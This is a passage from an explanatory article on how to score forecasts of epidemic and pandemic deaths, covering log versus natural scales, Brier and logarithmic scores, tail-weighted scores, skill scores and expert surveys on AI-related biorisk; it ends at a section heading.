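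Until its 2018/19 season, FluSight also used a version that gave credit for near misses by adding up the probabilities of neighbouring ranges. The organisers wanted a measure of accuracy that mattered in practice, but Bracher and colleagues point out that this version is improper too. The equivalent for pandemic deaths would be to count a forecast as right if it was within an order of magnitude. Suppose someone gives 30% to a toll of 10,000 to 100,000, 40% to 100,000 to 1 million, and 30% to 1 million to 10 million, and the rule also gives credit for the ranges on either side of the one that occurs. If 0 is a perfect score, this honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while putting 100% on the middle range scores 0 whichever of the three occurs. Scorers who want to give credit for near misses can use the CRPS or WIS, which reward closeness and are proper. In the FluSight data, the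 WIS agreed very closely with the near-miss score.

An improper score can still be useful if forecasters aren't competing to minimise it. Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2022), in *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules*, defend the normalised squared error, ((outcome − mean) / standard deviation)², as a check on confidence. It averages 1 for a forecaster whose stated mean and standard deviation are right, more than 1 for an overconfident forecaster and less than 1 for an overcautious one. It is improper because a forecaster can push it towards zero by stating a very large standard deviation. On the log scale, it is 1.0 for the wide forecast and 11.1 for the narrow one.

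## What changes when real epidemic forecasts are scored on the log scale

Bosse and colleagues scored a large set of real forecasts on both scales to see how much the choice matters. The forecasts came from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many teams in a common format. They covered reported cases and deaths in 32 locations one to four weeks ahead, and were issued between 8 March 2021 and 5 December 2022. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, so Bosse and colleagues used the WIS. For the log scale, they added 1 to every count and took natural logarithms before scoring.

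Seven models had forecasts of both cases and deaths, at all four horizons, on at least 46 dates. They included the hub's baseline and its ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams.

### What they removed

Bosse and colleagues dropped every observation that the hub had marked as a data anomaly, and any other negative weekly count, which can occur when a country corrects its earlier totals downwards. On average, each location lost 12.1 of its 92 weeks of case data and 12.4 weeks of death data, or about 13%. The results therefore describe forecasts of cleaner data than forecasters have during a crisis.

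They also dropped a few wildly inaccurate forecasts, which made up less than 0.2% of any model's forecasts but had distorted the averages. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts for weeks in which 100 people die. 999 of them miss by about 30 deaths, and a typing error turns the last one into a million. The average miss on the natural scale jumps from 30 deaths to about 1,030, while the average log error, in natural logarithms, goes from 0.30 to 0.31.

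Deleting such forecasts probably made the two scales look more alike than they would have with the raw submissions. Bosse and colleagues deleted them to show how the scale affects ordinary forecasts, and they say that a regular evaluation should usually keep them. A judge of pandemic forecasts has to keep them, because an enormous miss may be the most important fact about a forecaster.

### Peaks, upswings and rankings

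On the natural scale, scores were higher (worse) in countries with many cases or deaths and in weeks near a peak. On the log scale, scores were much more even across countries, and they rose when a forecast was far off in relative terms.

The two scales therefore emphasise different mistakes. Suppose that at the peak of a wave, a forecaster predicts that weekly deaths will rise from 1,000 to 2,000, but they stay at 1,000. Months later, the same forecaster predicts 50 deaths in a week and 100 people die. The first error is 20 times larger on the natural scale, but the two are equal on the log scale. The ensemble's forecasts for Germany had similar errors. Missing the end of a wave in May 2022 added a lot to its natural-scale score, while missing a rise in July 2021 added little. On the log scale, the missed peak mattered less and the missed rise mattered more.

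Model rankings for single forecasts were mostly similar on the log and natural scales, but less so at longer horizons. When Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over many weeks and countries, some models ranked considerably differently on the two scales. A model called ILM-EKF did better for cases on the log scale because it tended to overshoot, which the log scale penalizes less. The hub's baseline did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero, and an interval that reaches down to zero is very wide on the log scale. The ensemble came first on both scales.

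Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, made the same comparison for forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions in US states. The same five models led on both scales in each season, and the team found no notable differences overall. JHU_IDD-CovidSP was an exception in 2022–23. Its WIS was 88% higher than the baseline's on the natural scale, which put it last of 18, but 18% lower on the log scale, which put it sixth. Its median forecasts missed by an average of 175 admissions, against 80 for the baseline, yet its 95% intervals contained the outcome 80% of the time, against 74% for the baseline's. A few very large misses in large states or peak weeks would produce this combination.

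### Why the logarithm fits these data

The logarithm puts large and small outbreaks on an equal footing only if uncertainty grows in proportion to the count, and the square root does so if uncertainty grows with the square root of the count. To find out which was closer, Bosse and colleagues fitted this line to the natural-scale scores:

ln(WIS) = α + β × ln(median forecast)

Equivalently, the WIS is proportional to the median forecast raised to the power β. A slope β of 1 would fit the logarithm exactly, and a slope of 0.5 would fit the square root.

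| Weeks ahead | β for cases | β for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.885 |
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.891 |

With a slope of 0.867, a forecast ten times larger has a WIS about 7.4 times larger. The WIS would be 10 times larger with a slope of 1 and 3.2 times larger with a slope of 0.5. All eight slopes are closer to 1 than to 0.5.

Chance may explain why they fall short of 1. Bosse and colleagues simulated counts with a mean of μ and a variance of μ + μ²/10. The first term is the variance that independent random events would produce, and the second grows with the square of the mean. The standard deviation is 45% of the mean when μ is 10 and 32% when μ is 1,000, so small outbreaks are harder to predict in relative terms.

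Forecasts of small targets should therefore score slightly worse on the log scale, and they did. For case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000, the fitted scores differed by a factor of about 2 on the log scale and by a factor of more than 10 after a square-root transformation. So the logarithm is a good approximation for these data.

A weakness of the regression is that the theory assumes the forecaster's distribution is exactly right, whereas real scores also include the forecaster's mistakes. If the models made relatively larger mistakes in small countries, the slope would fall below 1 even if the underlying uncertainty were proportional to the count.

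### Choosing the constant in log(x + a)

The constant a that allows for zeros also determines how much small places count. The table shows the error, in natural logarithms, when a forecast is half the actual deaths in a small place and in a large one. Bosse and colleagues included the largest constant, 530, to show an extreme. It is ten times the median weekly death count in the European data.

| Constant a | 2 forecast, 4 died | 200 forecast, 400 died | Large error ÷ small error |
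|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| 530 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 65 |
| Natural scale | 2 deaths | 200 deaths | 100 |

Increasing a, the constant added to each count before taking the log, brings the weighting closer to that of the natural scale. When a is tiny, small places can dominate the average because their counts are often zero. If a forecaster expects one death and nobody dies, the error with a = 0.001 is 6.9, the same as forecasting a thousand times as many deaths as occurred in a large country. With a = 1, the error is 0.69, the same as forecasting twice as many. In the European data, the smallest locations had the most weight when a was 0.001.

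Bosse and colleagues added a = 1 to each count before taking logs, partly by convention. With this value, the baseline's penalty for spread became excessive in Germany in July 2021, when its 50% interval for cases included zero. They suggest a = 10 as one remedy. They also recommend plotting each location's average score for several values of a, and choosing the value that weights large and small places as the forecast's users would want. They drew their own plot from the ensemble's scores alone. A judge can do the same before comparing models, so that the choice of a can't favour one of them.

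### Should large outbreaks count for more?

Bracher and colleagues think that large outbreaks should dominate the average. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die deserves a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 die, whereas relative measures penalise both equally. Their objection was to the average percentage error, but it applies fully to the log error too.

The case for the log scale is that a small miss in a small place may mean the forecast failed to warn of a growing outbreak. If deaths there kept doubling every week, 4 deaths would become 512 seven weeks later. Bosse and colleagues don't try to settle which mistake is worse, and they want modellers to ask decision-makers what matters to them.

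Reporting scores on both scales, as they recommend, is the right default because differences between them are informative. A model that does well on the log scale and badly on the natural scale has probably followed the growth rate well in most places but overshot in a few large ones. A national planner and a planner in a small region would draw different conclusions from that.

The dispute also mixes the question of which places matter most with the question of how to measure error in each place. A judge can separate them by scoring on the log scale and weighting each location by its population. The weights don't depend on the forecast or the outcome, so the score stays proper. Weighting by the number of people who eventually died would reward forecasters for guessing high, just as measuring error as a percentage of the forecast does.

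### What forecast hubs do now

The CDC has moved towards the log scale. The evaluation by Mathis and colleagues used mainly the natural scale, with the log scale as a supplementary check. The CDC's later *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used the WIS of log-transformed counts relative to a baseline as its main measure, with the stated aim of reducing the influence of large counts. It left national forecasts out of the averages because national admissions are much larger than any state's. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) also used log-transformed relative WIS for the hospital-admission seasons from 2021/22 to 2024/25. The ensemble was among the top performers every year.

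The 2023–24 method, as CDC describes it, divides the geometric mean of a model's WIS values by that of the baseline. This calls for caution because a geometric mean averages the logarithms of the scores, which makes the result improper. Bosse and colleagues also used a geometric mean, but only to combine ratios of scores they had already averaged arithmetically. They note that even ordinary ratios to a baseline are strictly improper, though researchers consider them largely harmless.

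CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) again ranked models mainly by relative WIS. The ensemble came seventh of 39. It was also one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, which is harder to do by excelling in only a few large states. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed the rise in admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January 2026.

### From four weeks to a whole pandemic

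These studies show how the scale affects averages over many forecasts and that models struggle at turning points. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) covers about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. While cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts were well calibrated overall, but many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early, for example in late January instead of mid-February.

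A pandemic's total death toll depends heavily on when growth stops, which is what short-range models predict worst. Good scores on forecasts one to four weeks ahead are therefore weak evidence that a team could have forecast the total.

Forecasts also miss by much less at short range. In the regression by Bosse and colleagues, a forecast with a median of 100 weekly deaths had a log-scale WIS of about 0.21 one week ahead and 0.45 four weeks ahead. A point forecast that missed by a factor of 1.6 would also score 0.45. When misses are this small, the two scales usually lead to the same judgment of a single forecast, but they can lead to different judgments when misses are larger.

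We can't reliably extrapolate the four-week score to a year. If the error in the average growth rate stayed the same, the score would grow in proportion to time, from 0.45 at four weeks to 5.9 at a year, which corresponds to a factor of about 350. If errors accumulated like a random walk, with later ones partly cancelling earlier ones, the score would grow with the square root of time and reach 1.6, a factor of about 5. The rise from 0.21 to 0.45 is closer to the second pattern, but four weeks are too few to show which pattern would hold over several waves, with new variants and changing restrictions.

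The European data also contain far less independent evidence than their size suggests. They cover 32 locations for 92 weeks, but all the locations were in the same pandemic and often faced the same variants at about the same time. The data also start a year after the pandemic began, when forecasters had a good idea of how deadly the virus was, which someone forecasting total deaths in March 2020 lacked.

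## Score a stated probability that deaths will pass a threshold

Some forecasters give only the probability that deaths will pass a threshold, such as a 1% chance that a pandemic will kill more than 10 million people. The outcome is then yes or no, and it is the probabilities that can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, one forecaster might say 1% and another 0.1%.

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% | Difference |
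|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score if more than 10 million die | 4.61 | 6.91 | 2.30 |
| Logarithmic score if fewer die | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0091 |
| Brier score if more than 10 million die | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| Brier score if fewer die | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

If the disaster happens, the two forecasters' logarithmic scores differ by ln 10, or 2.30, as they would for any tenfold disagreement. Their Brier scores hardly differ, since both are close to 1, the worst possible score. If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecasters' scores are almost the same under either rule.

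Both scores are proper, but they can rank two forecasts differently when neither matches the true probability. The expected Brier score is the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities, plus a term that doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecast closer in percentage points scores better. A forecast of 1% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.1% if the true probability is above 0.55%, and a better expected logarithmic score if it is above 0.39%. If the true probability is 0.5%, the 0.1% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but the 1% forecast has the better expected logarithmic score because it is wrong by a factor of 2 rather than 5.

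### The dispute over small probabilities

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the logarithmic score far too sensitive to small probabilities. Someone who rounds a one-in-a-million chance down to zero gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs, which no later success can offset. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proved that only the quadratic rule, which for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score up to rescaling, has four desirable properties. One is that swapping the forecast and the true probability should not change the average loss relative to a correct forecast. With probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, that loss is 0.000081 per question either way under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, it is 0.0141 if 1% is true and 0.0067 if 0.1% is true.

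Defenders of the logarithmic score start from other properties. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, required that scores be additive, that they depend only on what was observed, and that they be strictly proper, and found that only the logarithmic score qualifies. He also showed that the Brier score for a single event is equivalent to a second-order approximation of the logarithmic score. If p is the probability given to what happened, expanding around p = ½ gives

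−ln p ≈ 2(1 − p)² + 0.19

and (1 − p)² is the Brier score. The approximation is good in the middle of the range. At p = 0.3, it gives 1.17 and the true value is 1.20. At p = 0.01 it gives 2.15 instead of 4.61, and at p = 0.001 it gives 2.19 instead of 6.91. On this view, the Brier score is a reasonable stand-in for everyday events that fails for rare ones.

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* strengthens an older proof that the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Both proofs apply only when there are at least three possible outcomes. A single threshold has two, yes and no, and in that case the Brier score also depends solely on that probability, so the proofs don't establish which score to use.

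The differences between the logarithmic and Brier scores matter more when a forecaster gives probabilities for several ranges of deaths. Suppose two forecasters both give 1% to more than 10 million deaths. One splits the rest 60% and 39% between the two lower ranges, and the other 98% and 1%. If more than 10 million people die, both get a logarithmic score of 4.61. The Brier score, added up over the three ranges, is 1.49 for the more even split and 1.94 for the lopsided one. Swapping the 60% and the 39% would leave the Brier score unchanged, so it doesn't reward a forecaster for putting more probability on the range closer to the actual toll.

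*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* also favours the logarithmic score. It concludes that, once the outcome is known, the quadratic score and the spherical score, another proper score, rank forecasters poorly compared with the logarithmic score. It also finds that in many situations the logarithmic score is the least affected when forecasters' satisfaction doesn't rise in proportion to their score, for example because they dislike risk.

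The logarithmic score is the better choice for pandemic deaths. A 1% chance of 10 million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 10,000. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know which probability is right, and the Brier score barely distinguishes them. Selten's objection still applies to a forecast of exactly zero, but a judge can refuse such forecasts.

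The forecasting platform Metaculus limits the forecast itself. According to its *Scores FAQ*, forecasters can enter only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. This avoids the fault in FluSight's old cap, which limited the penalty and so rewarded people for reporting zero. On Metaculus, someone who believes 0.01% does best by entering 0.1%, the closest permitted value. The drawback is that the platform can't distinguish a belief of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, and many disputes about catastrophes lie in that range.

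A question such as "Will deaths pass 10 million by 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the end. If the judge averages a forecaster's daily scores until the question resolves, the forecaster gains by overstating the probability at first and lowering it later, because only a yes can end the averaging early. Metaculus gives the example of a worker who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if not, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. On its scale, where higher is better, honest forecasts earn 36 points on average, while forecasting 99% on the first day and 5% afterwards earns 68. Metaculus therefore scores the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros. Under this rule, honest forecasts earn 56 points on average and the exaggerated ones earn 48.

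### How many questions settle a tenfold disagreement

The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores also measures how strongly the outcomes favour one over the other. If a judge began with no preference, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the better-scoring forecaster. A difference of 3.00 means odds of about 20 to 1, because ln 20 ≈ 3.00.

If 1% is the true probability, the 1% forecaster's average gain per question is

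0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) = 0.0230 − 0.0090 = 0.0141

Log scores here are measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 1% gains an average of 0.0141 nats per question over a forecast of 0.1%, so a lead of 3.00 nats takes about 213 independent questions. If the true probability is 0.1%, the 0.1% forecast gains only 0.0067 nats per question on average, and the same lead takes about 445 questions.

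| Disagreement | Average gain if the higher forecast is true | Questions for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 1% | 0.144 | 21 |
| 1% against 0.1% | 0.0141 | 213 |
| 0.1% against 0.01% | 0.0014 | 2,135 |

Each time the probabilities fall by a factor of ten, the judge needs about ten times as many questions.

The 213 is an average, and luck matters a lot when events are rare. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 12% chance that none of the 213 events happens, and the evidence then favours the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. If two events happen, which is the most likely number, the odds are 15 to 1 for the right forecaster. The chance of reaching 20 to 1 is only 36%, and raising that chance to 90% would take about 800 questions.

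The choice of score affects which forecaster does better over those 213 questions. If the true probability is 1%, the better forecaster has the lower total logarithmic score 88% of the time and the lower total Brier score 63% of the time. If it is 0.1%, the figures are 81% for the logarithmic score and 98% for the Brier score. The Brier score therefore tends to favour the lower forecast, so a judge who uses it will more often dismiss a justified warning.

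The questions also have to be independent, so asking about 50 countries in the same pandemic doesn't count as 50 tests. With one worldwide question a year, 213 questions would take more than two centuries. Lower thresholds, such as 10,000 deaths, give judges results sooner because outbreaks pass them more often. But they test a forecaster's judgment of ordinary outbreaks, which may not carry over to the rare enormous ones.

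### Why judging only the disasters rewards alarmists

People usually look up old forecasts after a disaster and praise whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the attention that economists received for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. It also describes the trial of Italian seismologists over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and the supreme court in Rome upheld their acquittal in 2015.

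Suppose one of 100 outbreaks kills more than 10 million people. An honest forecaster gives each outbreak a 1% chance of doing so, and an alarmist gives each 50%. On the deadly outbreak, the alarmist's logarithmic score is 0.69 and the honest forecaster's is 4.61, where lower is better. Over all 100 outbreaks, the alarmist's total is 69.3 and the honest forecaster's is 5.6.

The same thing happens with full distributions. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable signal and unpredictable noise, with the signal accounting for a third of the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and reported the true distribution. An "unconditional" forecaster ignored the signal and gave the same forecast every time. An "extremist" knew the signal but shifted every forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. Lower scores are better.

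| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | LogS, all cases | LogS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but the best on the top 5%. Extreme outcomes are mostly cases where the noise was large and positive, which nobody could foresee. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecaster's median was on average 0.67, too low by 1.33. The extremist's was 3.17, which was slightly closer, being too high by 1.17. If the signal is strong enough, the perfect forecaster also does best on the extremes, so the problem is worst for events that are hard to predict.

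A forecaster who expects to be judged only on disasters does best by forecasting as if a disaster were certain, so one who believes the probability is 1% would do best to say 100%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even separating forecasts by what happened biases the evaluation, making well-calibrated forecasts look too low for extreme events.

A judge can group forecasts by their stated probability without biasing the result, for example by collecting every occasion on which someone said 1% and checking whether the event happened about 1% of the time. Looking only at forecasts of COVID-19 would bias the result, because that outbreak is known to have killed millions. A judge should therefore also look up what the same forecasters said about earlier outbreaks, including those that died out. Someone who predicted millions of deaths from every one of them deserves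 little credit for being right in 2020.

### Scores that put weight on the tail

A judge who cares mostly about disasters can still use a proper score. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and a threshold-weighted CRPS gives some thresholds more weight than others:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The only change to the CRPS formula is a weight, w(x), which could be 1 for every threshold above 10 million deaths and 0 for the rest. The judge fixes the weights before the outcome is known and scores every outbreak, including those that killed few people. The score remains proper because each Brier score is proper and multiplying it by a fixed weight doesn't change which probability is best to report. But multiplying the whole score by a weight that depends on the actual toll makes it improper.

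In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575 on a threshold-weighted CRPS covering only the region above the top 5% mark. Lerch and colleagues found a similar pattern in real forecasts of US economic growth. A model whose volatility could change over time beat a simpler one over all quarters (CRPS of 0.29 against 0.33 for forecasts one quarter ahead). It lost narrowly when they scored only the weakest quarters, but was ahead again on the threshold-weighted score.

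They also tested a logarithmic version, the censored likelihood score. If the toll is above the threshold, the score is the ordinary logarithmic score. If it is below, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to staying below, regardless of how the forecast spread that probability over the lower tolls.

A drawback of threshold weighting is that, if no outcome reaches the threshold, the forecaster who gave the least probability to deaths above it gets the best score. This table shows the effect for the narrow and wide forecasts from earlier, both with a median of 100,000 deaths. It scores them on the log scale, with all the weight above 10 million deaths.

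| Actual deaths | twCRPS, narrow | twCRPS, wide | Censored likelihood, narrow | Censored likelihood, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 49.7 | 5.4 |

If a million people die, the narrow forecast wins on both scores, although it gave almost no probability to a toll that high. Its mistake lies below the threshold, where neither score counts it. If 100 million die, the wide forecast wins, by a small margin on the threshold-weighted CRPS and a huge one on the censored likelihood score.

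Lerch and colleagues measured how often such scores pick the better forecast. In one experiment, they drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared a forecast that was half right about the tail with one whose tail was too thin. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores picked the better forecast less often, until they almost never did. The threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score also picked the thin-tailed forecast more often. Weighting helped in an experiment where the thin tail was the true one, but the researchers suspect that it was favouring the thinner tail there too.

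The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) helps explain why weighting adds so little. If one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test of which one it is compares the probabilities they gave to the data. The difference between their unweighted logarithmic scores measures exactly that. A judge should therefore begin with the unweighted logarithmic score over all cases and use weighted scores to see where a difference comes from.

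### What no proper score can detect

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper score can reliably identify the forecaster who is right about the far tail. For any proper score and true distribution G, if some other distribution has a heavier tail than G, then there is a forecast whose tail is also heavier than G's but whose expected score is arbitrarily close to G's.

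The proof uses a forecast that mixes the two distributions, giving F a small weight λ and G the weight 1 − λ. However small λ is, F dominates the mixture far enough out, so the mixture's tail is as heavy as F's. But the mixture's expected score is worse than G's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so the difference approaches zero as λ does.

Suppose the true chance of a pandemic killing more than a billion people is 1 in a million, and F puts it at 10%. A forecast that gives F a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the true forecast the rest puts the chance at about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. Yet its expected logarithmic score is at most 0.001 nats worse than the true forecast's, so it would take at least 3,000 forecasts on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against it.

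The Brier and logarithmic scores can properly score a stated probability that deaths will pass a threshold. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how fast a tail shrinks and where it ends. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that high quantiles and averages over the tail are easier to score and are often what people need. For example, a health ministry can score forecasts of the average toll in the worst 5% of cases if it also asks for the toll that has a 5% chance of being exceeded and scores the two answers together.

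### A live case: AI and human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran into most of these difficulties in a 2025 survey. Its report, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, presents forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability that humans will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI systems reached certain abilities.

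The median expert said 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The generalists gave similar answers to the questions about AI abilities.

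Nobody can score the forecasts for 2028 yet, but we can check some of the others now. Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025.

The institute then surveyed 77 people about a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial and the forecasts. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models available in the summer of 2025. It measured the share who completed all three core tasks.

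| Forecast | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novices succeeding with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices succeeding with the internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |
| Outbreak caused by people in 2028 | 0.3% | Not yet known |

The median forecast was too high by a factor of 1.8 for the internet group and 5.2 for the AI group. The generalists came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Of the 65 respondents who saw the results, 26 then lowered their forecast for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

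Parry and colleagues also looked at whether respondents who were more accurate on the questions with known answers estimated the risk differently. The 15 most accurate had a median estimate of 0.18% before the results, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so even these respondents disagreed by a factor of more than 70.

In 2025, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI met a certain condition. AI had met it by the time of the later survey. Yet the later median was 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Perhaps the new respondents disagreed with the earlier ones. But people may also overestimate how much a new development will change their minds, so a judge should treat conditional probabilities with caution until the same people have answered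 again.

An older tournament shows a similar pattern. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 89 generalists and 80 experts gave estimates of biological risks that differed by up to a factor of 100 (0.01% against 1%). *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 short-range questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Short-range accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the rare risk.

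The outcome in 2028 won't do much to show which forecasts were better either, unless an epidemic happens. A quarter of the 77 respondents gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. A year without such an epidemic would favour 0.005% over 1% by odds of only 1.01 to 1, while an epidemic would favour 1% by 200 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the correct figure would take about 70 years on average if the true annual risk were 1%, and about 310 years if it were 0.005%.

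Even then, judges might not agree on whether people had caused the epidemic. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a similar question with a 2030 deadline, *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*. The answer depends on whether reputable sources find human bioengineering highly likely to be the cause. The question's rules state that the evidence may be inconclusive, and they exclude any findings about the origin of COVID-19. Even a few mistakes about the cause matter when the probability is small. If natural epidemics of this size occurred in 3% of years and investigators wrongly blamed people for one in ten, the errors alone would add 0.3 percentage points to the annual probability, as much as the entire median forecast.

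## Compare the miss with that of a simple baseline

Whether a tenfold miss is a good or poor result depends on how close a forecast made the same day without special insight could have come. Judges measure this with a baseline forecast.

### The same miss on two dates

Suppose a new disease appears, and forecasters know only that it will kill between 10,000 and 100 million people, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On a base-10 log scale, the toll lies between 4 and 8, and the best guess is the midpoint, 6, or 1 million deaths. That guess can miss by anything from 0 to 2 units, all equally likely, so it misses by 1 unit on average, which is a factor of ten. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten has therefore done about as well as someone who knew only the range.

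Once daily deaths have begun to fall, a crude rule is to double the toll so far, which assumes that deaths will fall at the same rate they rose. If this rule typically misses by a factor of 2, its base-10 log error is about 0.3. A forecast made on the same date that misses by a factor of 10 has a log error of 1, more than three times as large.

The baseline should use only what people knew on the day of the forecast, including obvious facts such as the number of deaths so far. If 500,000 people have already died, the baseline should not give a final toll of 100,000.

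In the running example, a baseline of 1 million would have been exactly right by luck. A judge should instead compare the two forecasters' misses with the baseline's average miss of 1 unit. Both forecasters do as well as the baseline on that comparison.

### Skill scores

A skill score puts the comparison into one number:

skill = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

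For errors and for the CRPS, a perfect score is 0, so the skill score is 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score). A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to atmospheric scientists, who needed it because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others. Atmospheric scientists usually use the historical record as the baseline, such as past temperatures in Seattle on 4 July.

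One simple baseline spreads its probability evenly from 10,000 to 100 million deaths on the log scale. If a million people die, its CRPS is 0.33. The narrow and wide forecasts from earlier, both with a median of 100,000, score 0.83 and 0.60, so their skill relative to the baseline is −1.5 and −0.8. If 100,000 people die instead, their skill is 0.9 and 0.6, so a skill score for a single outcome depends heavily on what the toll happens to be.

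Gneiting and Raftery also point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the score inside them is proper. Suppose a baseline gives a 10% chance that deaths will pass 10 million. Its Brier score is 0.81 if they do and 0.01 if they don't. Dividing a forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's therefore multiplies the penalty by 1.2 if deaths pass 10 million and by 100 if they don't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would get the best expected skill score by reporting 0.5%.

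Averaging the forecaster's and the baseline's scores over many questions before dividing removes most of this incentive, and the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it removes the incentive entirely, because nothing the forecaster reports can change the baseline's score.

Metaculus subtracts. Its Baseline score for a numerical question is

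100 × (ln(forecast's density at the outcome) − ln(baseline's density)) / 2

The baseline is a flat distribution over the question's range, with density 1 when the range has fixed ends. If the outcome can fall outside the range, the baseline puts 5% of its probability beyond each open end. Metaculus also adds 0.01 to every forecast's density to prevent infinite penalties. By November 2023 the average score on numerical questions was +13, which corresponds to giving the outcome about 1.3 times the baseline's density.

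What "flat" means depends on the axis. On a logarithmic axis from 10,000 to 100 million deaths, a flat distribution gives 25% to each order of magnitude. On an ordinary axis over the same range, it gives 90% to tolls above 10 million, which makes it a forecast of catastrophe. Here are the scores of the two forecasts, cut off at the ends of the range, if a million people die:

| Baseline score | Logarithmic axis | Ordinary axis |
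|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | −174 | −73 |
| Wide forecast | +7 | +126 |

The wide forecast barely beats the flat baseline on the logarithmic axis but beats it easily on the ordinary one, because the flat baseline changes with the axis. The gap between the two forecasters' scores is about the same on both axes. Without the added 0.01 it would be identical, because, as Du showed, changing the scale doesn't affect differences between logarithmic scores. For a death toll that could fall anywhere across several orders of magnitude, the logarithmic axis gives a more sensible comparison with the baseline.

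### Baselines from the latest counts

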